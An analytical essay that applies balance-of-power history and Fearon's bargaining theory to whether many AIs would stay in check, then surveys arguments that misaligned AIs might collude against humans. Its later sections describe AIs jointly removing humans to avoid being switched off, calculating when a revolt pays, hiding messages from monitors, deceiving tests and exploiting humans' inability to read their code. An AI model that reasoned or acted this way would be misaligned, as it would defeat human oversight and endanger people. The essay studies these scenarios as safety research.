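Part of the disagreement is over what "stability" means. Deutsch and Singer counted a system as stable if it kept its essential characteristics, no nation became dominant, most members survived and large-scale war did not occur. A system can meet some of these conditions and not others. Europe fought constantly between 1495 and 1815 but remained multipolar, while China under a single emperor had no rival states left to fight one another. Only the condition about dominance bears directly on whether a world of many AIs would last, and such a world might last and still be violent.

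### Does balancing usually work?

Waltz's theory fits modern Europe best. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) checked whether the pattern holds elsewhere, using eight case studies covering more than two thousand years of international politics. The findings contradict any theory that predicts a general tendency toward balance. Some systems stayed balanced and others came under a dominant power, and factors outside balance-of-power theory best explained the difference. Hui similarly lists classical Greece, the ancient Middle East, ancient India and the classical Maya as places where domination prevailed.

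The evidence from Europe is more favourable to balancing. Jack Levy, a political scientist who has studied European wars from 1495 onward, wrote in 2003 that the balancing mechanism "almost always works successfully to avoid hegemony". But in later work with William Thompson he found that European states often formed coalitions against the strongest land power and much less often against the strongest sea power. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers mostly want access to markets, so other great powers have less reason to fear losing territory to them.

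### How Qin conquered its rivals

In the centuries before Qin's rise, Chinese states repeatedly stopped one another from dominating, much as Waltz would predict. Jin checked Chu in 632 BC, and after a century of rivalry the two made peace in 546. Wu captured Chu's capital in 506, overextended itself, and fell to its neighbour Yue in 473. Wei became the strongest state and attacked Zhao and then Han, but Qi intervened and defeated it both times. Qi later sought dominance itself, and an alliance crushed it in 284.

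Qin was an unlikely winner, having lost strategic land to Wei between 419 and 385 BC. In 356 BC it began reforms that other states had already tried in part, and it carried them out more thoroughly. Officials chosen for ability replaced the nobility, and an administrative hierarchy reached from the court down to individual households. Qin gave land to every registered man, taxed almost everything above subsistence, and introduced universal conscription. Soldiers won land and honours for victories and could face torture or death for desertion.

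By Hui's count, Qin started 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers in the three centuries before the reforms of 356 BC, and 51 of the 95 after. It won 47 of those 51. Other states responded with an alliance only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the other three defeated it but did not do enough damage to stop its rise.

The states threatened by Qin failed to unite partly because resistance was expensive and each state gained if others did the fighting while it seized land from a weaker neighbour. In as many as 27 of the 95 wars after 356 BC, the other six powers attacked one another, and Qin often invaded while they were fighting each other. It also wasn't clear for a long time that Qin was the main danger, because Qi was stronger until about 288. An alliance against Qi destroyed its power in 284, which removed a state that might have held Qin back.

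Zhao, for example, was still strong enough to resist Qin. It had reformed its army in 307 BC, but it used its new strength to conquer a smaller neighbour and expand in the north. In 279, Qin wanted to attack Chu without a threat from behind, so it asked Zhao for peace, and Zhao agreed. Qin attacked Zhao itself in 262. Zhao's army held out for two years, until Qin bribed officials at the Zhao court to have the commander dismissed. The army then suffered a crushing defeat.

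Qin also relied on deception in diplomacy. In 312 BC it offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to break his alliance with Qi. After he did so, Qin gave him only six *li*. He then launched two badly planned attacks in revenge, lost both, and gave up 600 *li* of Chu's territory.

By 257 BC Qin held about half the territory in the system, and the other six states together could no longer match it. Even so, an alliance under a single general defeated Qin's armies in 247 and pushed them back to the Yellow River. Qin then paid officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne, and the king of Wei dismissed him. The alliance dissolved, and no effective one followed. Between 230 and 221 Qin conquered all six states, one after another.

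Qin kept expanding even as conquest took more resources, because it had found ways to gain strength from its victories. It took nearby land first and used it as a base for the next campaign, and it killed defeated soldiers in huge numbers so that losers could not easily recover. Its rivals had also built hierarchical administrations, which made them easier to take over whole, and Qin turned them into new prefectures and counties. Like a self-improving AI, Qin could use its lead to extend that lead, though it did so through conquest instead of research.

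Qin's conquest of the other six Warring States is evidence that more poles do not always make an order safer. Each of the six could leave the fighting to the other five.

### Why Europe stayed divided

Hui asks why European conquerors did so badly, rather than treating Europe as normal and asking what went wrong in China. She mostly blames how they paid for war. France and the Habsburgs, the two leading rivals from 1495, hired mercenaries, borrowed heavily, and sold public offices to the rich. These "self-weakening expedients", as she calls them, raised armies quickly, but mercenaries mutinied when rulers couldn't pay, lenders took control of future tax revenue, and officials who had bought their posts pocketed much of the state's income. Even the strongest states rarely won decisively or held what they took, and many wars ended roughly where they had begun.

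European rulers were also less ruthless towards one another than the rulers of Qin. They needed defeated states as allies, so they did not slaughter captured armies, and they rarely broke diplomatic norms without a decent excuse.

Revolutionary France broke with the old methods by introducing direct rule, conscription, national taxation and promotion on merit. By 1810, in Hui's view, it was on the verge of putting Europe on China's path to unification under one state. Napoleon failed partly because his reforms were so new and dramatic that they alarmed other states, whereas Qin's had seemed like a stronger version of what other states already did. Britain was determined to stop him. The states he conquered also had weaker administrations than the Chinese ones, which made them harder to absorb.

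In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel asks why nobody rebuilt the Roman Empire in Europe. He argues that the kings who replaced the emperors came to reward their warriors with land instead of collecting taxes to pay them, which weakened central government. He also points to the Church, which became a separate centre of authority, and to geography. Mountains and a broken coastline divided Europe, and most of it lay far from the Eurasian steppe, whose mounted armies gave Chinese rulers a strong reason to maintain large unified states.

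Scheidel and Hui therefore differ on how close Europe came to unification. Scheidel thinks deep obstacles made a new continental empire unlikely at each of the turning points he examines, while Hui thinks the outcome depended on choices, several of which could have gone the other way. Both give much more weight to a ruler's ability to draw soldiers and money from conquered land than to the idea that threatened states automatically unite.

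### Why rivals fight instead of making a deal

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's doubts about deals between AIs have a counterpart in the study of war. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the standard account of when rational states can't trust each other to keep a bargain. He starts by asking why wars happen at all, since war destroys things that both sides value and there should therefore be a settlement that both would have preferred beforehand.

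In his example, two states divide $100. Either can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each side. Any split that gives both more than $30, from $31/$69 to $69/$31, is better for both than fighting. The costs of war create this bargaining range, and higher costs widen it.

A shift in power can prevent a deal even though the bargaining range still exists. Suppose that $100 is available every year for ten years, and the winner of a war takes everything from then on. State B is stronger today and has a 70% chance of winning. Next year, State A will have finished arming, and B's chance will fall to 30%. These numbers are illustrative additions to Fearon's example.

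- If B attacks now, it expects 70% of $1,000 minus the $20 cost, or $680.
- If B waits, the most A can give it this year is the whole $100. From next year B's threat to fight is worth only 30% of $900 minus $20, or $250, and A has no reason to offer more. Waiting is worth at most $350.

So B attacks. Yet if A could commit to paying B $70 a year for all ten years, B would get $700 and A would get $300, and both would do better than in a war, which is worth only $280 to A. B can't trust such a promise because A would have a strong incentive to break it in the second year. This is called a commitment problem, in which both sides can see a better bargain but one of them can't be trusted to keep it.

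Whether B attacks depends on how quickly its chance of winning falls. If that chance fell by three percentage points every year, from 70% at first to 43% in the final year, A could always give B enough of that year's $100 to make waiting worthwhile. If it fell by the same 27 points in a single year, B would attack.

Fearon's own model runs forever and gives a general condition. Let p₁ be A's chance of winning a war now, p₂ its higher chance from the next period on, c the cost of war to B as a share of what is at stake in one period, and δ a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much both sides value the next period compared with this one. B attacks if

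δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

When the future matters almost as much as the present, δ is close to 1 and the right-hand side is close to zero, so even a modest rise in A's strength is enough for war.

B fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger, and need not fear an attack. The argument holds even if each side understands the other perfectly and knows that both would like to avoid a war.

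Fearon applies the argument to 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growing army, and Austria-Hungary feared that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia had grown. He thinks this made Berlin much more willing to run a serious risk of war, though it didn't cause the war by itself.

He identifies two other obstacles that matter for AI. One is a large advantage from striking first. He compares it to two gunslingers with no sheriff, who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. If war would cause each side losses worth 20% of what is at stake, no peaceful split can hold when a side's chance of winning is more than 40 percentage points higher if it attacks first than if it is attacked first. He notes that even in 1914 leaders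 did not reason in quite such extreme terms. Powell (2006) later showed that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power, drives preventive wars, first strikes, and conflicts over territory that would strengthen whoever gained it.

The other obstacle is private information. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, many Russians badly underestimated the Japanese army. Japan could not correct them because Russia had no reason to believe its claims of strength, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

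Fearon also writes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away or limiting some of the sources of its new strength. European powers did something like this when a state that gained territory let its rivals make compensating gains. In the ten-year example, A would have to give B another $330 up front, but would still be better off than if they fought.

### Would AI systems behave like states?

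People who apply this literature to AI have mostly kept states as the actors. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, argues that Fearon's two causes, especially commitment problems, significantly raise the risk of pre-emptive war as one state gets close to artificial superintelligence. A state whose rival is about to have it is in B's position. The argument depends only on governments expecting AI to shift power quickly, so it would apply even if the AIs themselves had no wish to compete.

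Fearon and Hui don't apply these ideas to the AIs, so what follows is inference from their arguments.

Fast AI progress makes Fearon's problem worse. AIs might negotiate much faster than diplomats, but in the example, B attacks because A can't give it enough while the shift is under way, and holding more meetings in the same year doesn't increase the $100 available. To prevent the attack, the rising side would need something valuable to hand over early.

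AIs may have an option that states lacked. A state that gives up a province loses it, but an AI developer can give a rival a copy of its model and keep the original. If both then have the same capabilities, much of the shift in power that made an attack attractive disappears. Computer chips are more like provinces, since only one side can use a given chip at a time. A developer would also have to believe that sharing its lead was better than risking an attack.

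Followers in AI can also copy the leader without its consent, which was much harder for Qin's rivals. They knew roughly what Qin was doing, but copying it meant reorganising a country's taxes and army, and by the time Qin was the obvious threat, most of them were too weakened by defeats to do so.

But the ease of copying would also make conquest far more rewarding. According to Hui, the last effective check on domination is often the conqueror's inability to absorb what it takes. Napoleon had to govern reluctant populations through weak local administrations. An AI that gained control of a rival's data centre could run copies of itself there, with no population to govern or officials to train. Of all the differences between AIs and states, this one most favours collapse, because it would make AI conquests at least as rewarding as Qin's.

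Distance would protect AIs less than it protected states, because a cyberattack doesn't weaken as it travels. Data centres still stand on a country's territory, though, and its army can defend them. If Levy and Thompson are right that leading sea powers provoked less resistance than land powers, AIs that compete for customers and computing power without threatening anyone's land might also provoke less. Rivals could then be slow to unite against a front-runner. They would be slower still if its strongest system were secret, since the Chinese states failed to see Qin as the main threat even when its armies were in the field.

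Waltz's two conditions for balance-of-power politics, anarchy and members that wish to survive, may not hold for AIs either. As long as governments can enforce contracts and shut down data centres, AIs don't live in anarchy, and a weak AI may be able to rely on a court where a weak state would have needed an ally. AIs may also care less about survival. States usually resist absorption even when their conqueror offers good terms. An AI that cares about some outcome in the world, but not especially about its own existence, might accept being replaced by a merged system that pursued a compromise between its goals and its rival's. Balance-of-power theory is little help in predicting what such AIs would do.

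## Why would rival AIs side with each other against humans?

A world of many AIs could become unipolar without any of them pulling ahead, if the AIs cooperated closely enough to act as one. Yudkowsky made the best-known argument for this in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022; AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). In points 34 and 35, he addresses the hope that AIs with different goals would keep one another in check.

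In point 34, Yudkowsky imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity, and thinks the natural outcome is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". In point 35, he rejects plans to protect people by playing AIs off against one another. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a blog post by Bayesian Investor, replies to both points and sums up the worry that the AIs might respect checks and balances among themselves, yet behave towards humans like an unchecked government that has little need for them.

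The argument needs four things to be true:

- The AIs gain more by cooperating with each other than by leaving humans in control.
- Humans can't join the AIs' bargain, for example because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.
- The AIs are similar enough in ability that each needs the others' cooperation, and far enough above humans that they don't need ours.
- The AIs care about the long-term future, so a share of it outweighs anything people can offer them now.

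Yudkowsky states the first two and mostly takes the other two for granted.

Yudkowsky restated the argument in an online discussion with Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, who had proposed ways to stop AIs from colluding. Yudkowsky wrote that if twenty entities much smarter than you would all do better by cooperating, there is "a certain hubris" in imagining that you can get them to betray each other. Drexler replied that dismissing a promising approach to safety requires something like a theorem, not remarks about generic "smart entities". Yudkowsky didn't expect a formal proof. He accepted that some possible set of twenty superintelligences would contain a traitor, but doubted that this would help humanity.

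### What two AIs with different goals can gain

One participant in the discussion objected that AIs with unrelated long-term goals would be enemies, because each wants to rebuild the galaxy in its own way and whatever one controls, the other doesn't. The participant concluded that the game between them is zero-sum, meaning that their payoffs always add up to the same total, so nothing can be good for both.

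Another participant answered with a comparison that Yudkowsky endorsed. Two AIs can remove humans together and then flip a coin for the future, or they can fail to cooperate and give humans time to switch both of them off. If controlling the future is worth 1 to each AI and anything else is worth 0, the payoffs are these:

| Outcome | First AI | Second AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI gets the future | 1 | 0 | 1 |
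| Second AI gets the future | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| They remove humans and flip a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Humans switch both off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total payoff falls to 0 in the last row, so the game isn't constant-sum. Each AI prefers the coin flip, or any other chance of winning, to certain shutdown.

The game would be constant-sum only if each AI disliked its rival's victory as much as it valued its own. Suppose an AI values its own win at 1, its rival's win at −1 and both being shut down at 0. A coin flip between the two wins is then worth (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × −1) = 0, which is no better than shutdown. This would be the case if one AI wanted as many paperclips as possible and the other wanted as few as possible. But if one wanted paperclips and the other wanted staples, the game would not be constant-sum, because the paperclip AI would consider a universe full of staples no worse than an empty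 one.

Yudkowsky agreed that two AIs with exactly opposite goals might turn on each other, but he thought building such a pair would require far more control over AI goals than current training gives. The objector thought a goal would be easy to invert mathematically, but granted that this didn't make the approach a useful strategy.

The two sides were partly describing different situations. The objector assumed that humans couldn't switch off AIs much smarter than themselves, so one AI would always end up owning the future, and the last row of the table would never occur. If humans can still switch the AIs off, the AIs have a strong common interest in ending that ability. That common interest disappears if humans have already lost the ability, but humans then have much less to bargain with.

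Two AIs could both do better by dividing the future than by flipping a coin for all of it. If an AI's goal has diminishing returns, so that the first galaxy matters more to it than the thousandth, half the universe is worth more than half as much to it as the whole. For example, if the value is the square root of the share, half is worth about 0.71, while the coin flip has an expected value of 0.5.

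Still, two AIs may fail to reach a deal even when both can see that they would gain from it. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Stefan Torges (2021) of the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that bargaining between several AI systems could fail catastrophically, and that aligning each system wouldn't sufficiently address this risk. Fearon's account of war gives reasons to take the risk seriously, since it describes how states can fight even when both would prefer a settlement. But a failed bargain between AIs wouldn't necessarily help humans, who might be caught in the resulting war.

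### Why not give humans a share?

The coin-flip example compares cooperation among AIs with certain shutdown, but humans could offer something better than shutdown. Suppose a joint revolt succeeds with probability q, and failure leaves the AIs with nothing. Suppose also that a peaceful deal would let humans keep a share h of the future while the AIs divided the rest. If the AIs value shares in proportion to their size, revolt is better for them when

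q > 1 − h

If humans insist on keeping 90% of the future, a revolt is worthwhile for the AIs at any chance of success above 10%. If humans ask for only 1%, the chance must be above 99%. These thresholds don't depend on the number of AIs, as long as the AIs would divide what they get in the same way after a deal as after a revolt.

Even very powerful AIs might rather leave humans a small share than take a small risk of losing everything. Such a deal falls within the bargaining range in Fearon's theory, so gains from cooperation among the AIs don't by themselves explain why humans would get nothing.

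The share that humans can safely demand shrinks as AIs become stronger. If a takeover had a 99.9% chance of success, that share would be 0.1%. A deal that suits AIs today might not suit them in five years, and by then humans may be unable to enforce it. This is a commitment problem, since AIs may be unable to make a credible promise to honor the deal as humans lose relative power. The coalition argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that AIs can solve this problem with one another but not with humans.

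### Could an AI ally with humans instead?

The objector also complained that the example treated humans as a threat to remove, when they could equally be a player. Two AIs and humanity can form three pairs. The objector thought that, in advance, humans were as likely to ally with one AI against the other as the two AIs were to ally against humans.

The objection works if humans are strong enough to matter and differ from the AIs only in strength. To see how much strength matters, suppose each AI has 45 units of power, humans have 10, and allies divide what they win in proportion to their strength. The table shows the share of the future the first AI can expect under two assumptions about how wars are decided.

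| First AI's ally | Stronger side always wins | Odds match strength |
|---|---|---|
| The second AI | 50% | 45% |
| Humans | 82% | 45% |

If the stronger side always wins, humans are the better ally for the first AI because they are weak. Their 10 units are enough to make its side the stronger one, and they take only a small share of the winnings. If strength only improves the odds of winning, the first AI has no reason to prefer one ally over the other.

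The outcome then depends on other considerations, and several count against humans. Fighting a near-equal would probably destroy much more than fighting humans. Humans who allied with one AI would also face a partner more than four times as strong once the other AI was gone, and would get their share of the winnings only if that partner kept its word. The objector expected an alliance between two AIs to break down eventually too, because one would become strong enough to overpower the other, but humans would already have lost by then.

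Shared goals could instead lead some AIs to side with humans. The objector thought it unrealistic that none of twenty AIs would be even partly aligned with humanity. Partly aligned AIs would have a reason to join forces, and they might make up for one another's faults. If one AI wanted to preserve humans but remove their capacity for pleasure, and another wanted to preserve them and increase it, the obvious compromise would be to preserve humans and leave that capacity unchanged. The remaining AIs would share only a temporary interest in winning.

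A skeptic replied that the AIs might still kill everyone at once and divide up the universe, and the only difference would be that people "might like a little bit" of what the AIs made. In the objector's example, both AIs want living humans, which is already a substantial success at alignment. Two AIs that shared only a faint liking for human music, say, could not make that compromise. So the possibility of an alliance between humans and AIs weakens the claim that AIs would inevitably unite against us, but how much depends on how well aligned some of the AIs are.

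### Why humans might have no seat at the table

Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to cooperate with another if it can model the other's likely reasoning well enough to predict cooperation in return. He thinks humans would be excluded from such deals because they can't model a superintelligence that well. If they could, he added, they wouldn't need several AIs, because they could negotiate with one or, better still, build one that they knew would cooperate.

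Yudkowsky's argument leaves out deals that work through ordinary incentives. People trade with companies whose inner workings they don't understand, because a company that cheats can be taken to court and lose its reputation. The argument rules out such deals with an AI only if humans and their institutions can no longer deter it with any punishment.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023) reaches the same conclusion without assuming that AIs can read each other's minds. It starts from the observation that oligarchs who hate and fear each other still exploit the rest of a country together, and that rival colonial powers have sometimes done the same to the people they colonised. The essay attributes this to the powerful being able to communicate with each other more, and faster, than everyone else can.

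Rival AIs could side with each other against humans without any loyalty between them. Suppose humans offer an AI a reward for informing on its rival. The offer might be attractive at first, but the two AIs may exchange thousands of messages about other matters before humans next meet with that AI. Either AI can use the offer as a bargaining chip, and hints about it soon reach the rival, which becomes harder to trap and makes a better offer. Each round of negotiation gives the AIs another chance to protect their interests, and humans are present at very few of them.

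This argument is more robust than Yudkowsky's because it applies even to AIs only somewhat better than people at dealing with each other. But it supports a weaker conclusion, since frequent contact explains why insiders get better terms than outsiders, and outsiders often still get something. Prosecutors and defence lawyers share a jargon and meet far more often than either meets a given defendant, yet the legal system mostly works for the people they represent. Judges and professional rules limit what the lawyers can agree between themselves, and an AI coalition would need a similar outside authority over it to protect people's interests.

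The speed advantage also depends on the AIs being able to talk freely. As long as humans run the hardware, they can decide which systems may exchange messages and record what is sent, although the essay predicts that superintelligences will hide messages inside ordinary text.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, assembled an online supplement to his and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). One of its pages, *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, calls it a "hard call" whether one dominant AI or several comparable ones will emerge, which is less confident than *AGI Ruin* might suggest. Several AIs might also fuse or build a single successor that represents all their goals.

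The page then argues that even if separate AIs formed a lasting civilisation with laws and property, it wouldn't protect humans. The AIs might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to be visibly trustworthy, or jointly oversee the building of a third AI that both trust. Whether any of this would work is a separate question, which matters as much for peace among the AIs as for their treatment of us. Humans could be invited to help oversee the third AI, but the page argues that we probably couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat us.

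The page argues that a legal right without power behind it doesn't last, using the analogy of a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. Nobody could say when or how this arrangement would end, but everyone would expect the human residents to end up in charge. The analogy exaggerates how weak humans would be at the start compared with AIs. The mice didn't write the laws or build the city, and they can't enforce its rules, whereas humans would begin with all of these advantages. The disagreement is about how long humans would keep them.

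### Would AIs respect human property for their own sake?

Recent replies to the coalition argument propose ways to give AIs a reason to include humans in their coalitions. Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game-theoretic models to argue that, under today's law, humans and AIs are likely to be trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. An AI that can't own anything or enforce a contract has little to lose from a conflict. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AIs make contracts, hold property and bring legal claims, as corporations can. Each side could then gain from continued trade, which it would stand to lose by attacking.

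In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi says Salib and Goldstein envision AIs that still want to employ humans for work such as maintaining data centres. This reason for peace with humans would disappear if robots could do that work more cheaply. Bayesian Investor similarly expects AIs that become general-purpose agents to stop relying on human employers.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi proposes giving AIs the right to earn wages, own property and make contracts. His argument is meant to hold even if AIs no longer need human workers. He says secure property is a focal point, a rule that everyone follows because they expect everyone else to. If AIs seized the property of humans who no longer worked and lived only on their investments, they would weaken the rule that protects their own property. Even an AI that didn't care about humans would have a selfish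 reason to leave them alone.

MIRI's page answers this kind of argument with the example of a farmer who takes eggs from his hen. Other people don't consider him a thief or refuse to do business with him. In the same way, AIs could take from humans and still trust one another. History gives MIRI's view some support, since societies with strong property rights for their own members have seized land from other peoples and kept slaves.

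Assadi's argument is stronger if AIs would see an obvious line between themselves and humans. That line is easy to draw in a world with twenty superintelligences of nearly equal ability and nobody else above the human level. In a world with thousands of AIs of widely varying ability, many would be closer to humans than to the strongest AIs. A rule that let the strong take from the weak would threaten them too, and even the strongest AI might fear falling behind later, so AIs in this world would have more reason to defend a rule that covered everyone.

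A gradual takeoff might also make the existing rules harder to replace, because each generation of AIs would enter an economy that already relied on those rules. Defenders of the coalition argument reply that AIs could negotiate a new legal system and bring it into force once humans were gone. Thousands of parties that depended on a legal system would find it much harder to replace it than to agree that a different one would be better, though twenty parties might manage to replace it.

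### Which AIs does the argument apply to?

The twenty superintelligences in Yudkowsky's example are equals. The coalition argument is strongest in cases like this, when the AIs are far more capable than humans but close to one another in ability. If one AI is far ahead of the others, it doesn't need them and can try to take over alone. If the AIs are not far above humans, people can understand their dealings and offer them useful help. The period when both conditions hold could be long in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one it might last only until the leader was able to attack its rivals.

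Humans could also lose without any pact among the AIs. One defender of Yudkowsky's view imagined an AI that discovered a technology able to kill all humans but not its AI rivals. The defender expected it to use the technology and then go on competing or cooperating with the other AIs as before. The rivals wouldn't have to help, as long as none of them cared to stop it. The world would still be multipolar after all the humans were dead.

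Long-term goals matter because the outcomes in the coin-flip example are shares of the future. A system that cares only about finishing its current task has little reason to risk anything for half the galaxy. Drexler argued that large language models, which learn by predicting text, can imitate agents without being agents that bargain over the world. Developers now train many of these models further to carry out long tasks, so his description fits current agents less well, but a system that works for hours towards a goal may still not care what happens in a hundred years. AIs might acquire long-term goals by accident in training, or because people want assistants that look after their interests for decades. The coalition argument doesn't include an estimate of how often either would happen.

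Yudkowsky granted Drexler one point, saying he could "definitely buy" that people could keep relatively weak AGI systems from cooperating. But he asked how people would use those systems to stop stronger AIs from destroying the world six months later. He also thought it was dangerous to have AIs spy on one another, because spying requires them to think about minds and deception. He would rather build one AI that thought only about nanotechnology, though he didn't expect that to work.

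Drexler proposed using the weaker systems to prepare defences before stronger AIs arrived. The weaker systems could design and test protective technology, and humans could deploy it on a large scale and limit the resources available to future attackers. He compared this to bolting a table to the floor so that nobody could flip it. Any coalition the stronger systems formed might then have only limited effect. This would work only if careful developers had enough time with the weaker systems before somebody less careful built the stronger ones. One participant doubted they would, guessing that the specialised route would take at least a hundred times the resources going into general, highly capable systems.

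## Could AIs make agreements that none of them would break?

The coalition argument assumes that AIs can solve the commitment problem with one another but not with humans. But two misaligned AIs planning to share the future would have no court to enforce their deal. People who expect AIs to solve this problem have suggested that they could read each other's programs, rely on the fact that they reason alike, merge into one successor, or trust each other because they are copies of the same model.

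### Reading each other's programs

The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose, once and without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use these payoffs, with the first player's listed first:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
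|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **First player defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does, so both defect and get 0, although each would get 2 if both cooperated. Two AIs with a secret pact are in the same position if each would gain by reporting the other to its overseers. In their case, cooperating means colluding.

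In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which the players submit computer programs to choose for them, and each program can read the other's code first. He called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. If both players submit the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect", both get 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 0. So neither has a reason to cheat, even though they meet only once.

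Tennenholtz also proved that programs able to read each other's code can sustain any possible outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, these outcomes include mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and deals that favor one player. Reading code can therefore make a deal safe to keep, but the players still have to agree on which deal to make.

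The identical-program test is also brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), by Andrew Critch, notes that if one player writes the program in C++ and the other in Python, they will defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, proposes a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can find a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Nobody can exploit FairBot as long as its system of logic proves only true statements.

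When two FairBots meet, each seems to need the other to decide first, but a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that they will cooperate. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If it had a proof, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. This reasoning can itself be proved from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem the statement has a proof, and both FairBots cooperate. This works even if they are written in different programming languages, and Critch showed that it also works for programs that can only search for proofs up to a certain length.

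Barasz and colleagues thought it wasteful that FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates. Their PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but takes advantage of the program that always cooperates. AIs that behaved like PrudentBot would keep their word to one another and cheat anyone who couldn't respond to being cheated, including humans if they couldn't read an AI's code or punish it.

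Programs can also simulate their opponents, but two programs that simulate each other may never stop. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program that cooperates without simulating with a small probability and otherwise copies its simulated opponent. If that probability is 5%, two such programs stop after about 19 nested simulations on average, and both cooperate. A player who always defects against it earns 3 about 5% of the time, or 0.15 on average, far less than the 2 it would get by cooperating.

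Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, prefer simulation to proofs partly because it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. But simulation is harder with three players. If the first player sees the second defect in a simulation, it can't tell whether the second is cheating or punishing the third for cheating, so it doesn't know whom to punish. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same stream of random numbers. They prove that without a shared stream, simulation can't sustain every deal that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. A coalition of twenty AIs would have to settle many such questions about who cheated first.

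*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) considers whether players that use different methods would still cooperate with each other. FairBot and PrudentBot do, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that another natural pair does not. One program defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and the other cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. When they meet, the first defects while the second cooperates, however long they search for proofs.

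### When AIs can see only part of each other

Rival AIs would probably not see each other's full code, so Duclaux and colleagues simulated eight simple programs that received only partial information about which of the others they were facing. Each program cooperated if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. The researchers measured transparency on a scale from 0, where the information revealed nothing, to 1, where it identified the opponent exactly.

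When programs required 80% confidence, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and populations reached it in every simulation where successful programs became more common. The threshold was 0.14 or lower when programs required only 50% confidence, and when they required certainty, they needed full transparency to cooperate. These are toy programs, and the sharp threshold depends on an unproven assumption about how long certain proofs must be. Under the opposite assumption, cooperation still appears at high transparency.

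Duclaux and colleagues also prove a result that doesn't depend on those details. If each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but behaves differently, partial transparency leaves the outcomes the same as in the ordinary game. Testing has this weakness, since an AI that watches a potential partner on test cases learns little if the partner can tell them from real situations.

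Even if two AIs can read all of each other's code, they can't rely on an agreement unless the code they read is the code that will run. A player in Tennenholtz's game can't replace its program after the exchange, but an AI or its owner could. The AIs would therefore need some way to check each other's hardware and detect later changes.

Christiano, who helped write the FairBot paper, doesn't expect early AIs to trust one another this way. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he argues that early systems will be so messy that they can reason about one another's code only by looking at behaviour and using the same tools as humans. He accepts that reading code may matter in the long run, but thinks Yudkowsky assumes without argument that it will matter soon.

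### Language models as readers of code

An AI might not need proofs if it could judge roughly what another program will do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of an opponent's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models read 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' names were hidden and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled.

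Whether that is accurate enough depends on the stakes. Suppose a partner will cooperate only if it reads an AI's program as cooperative, and it reads the program correctly with probability *q*. With the payoffs in the table, keeping the deal earns the AI 2*q* − (1 − *q*) points on average and cheating earns it 3(1 − *q*), so keeping the deal is better when *q* is above two-thirds. If being betrayed loses the AI 20 points instead of 1, *q* must be above 92%. An AI that joined a failed revolt might lose everything, so *q* could have to be much higher still. A partner trying to deceive would also write code harder to read than the programs in the test.

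Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the open-weight model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. They told some copies only to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and the rest to use deception where it helped. Each agent could see its opponent's previous program before rewriting its own. The deceptive agents wrote misleading code but didn't score much better than their opponents. In a simulation of long-run competition, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the agents told only to maximise their score won.

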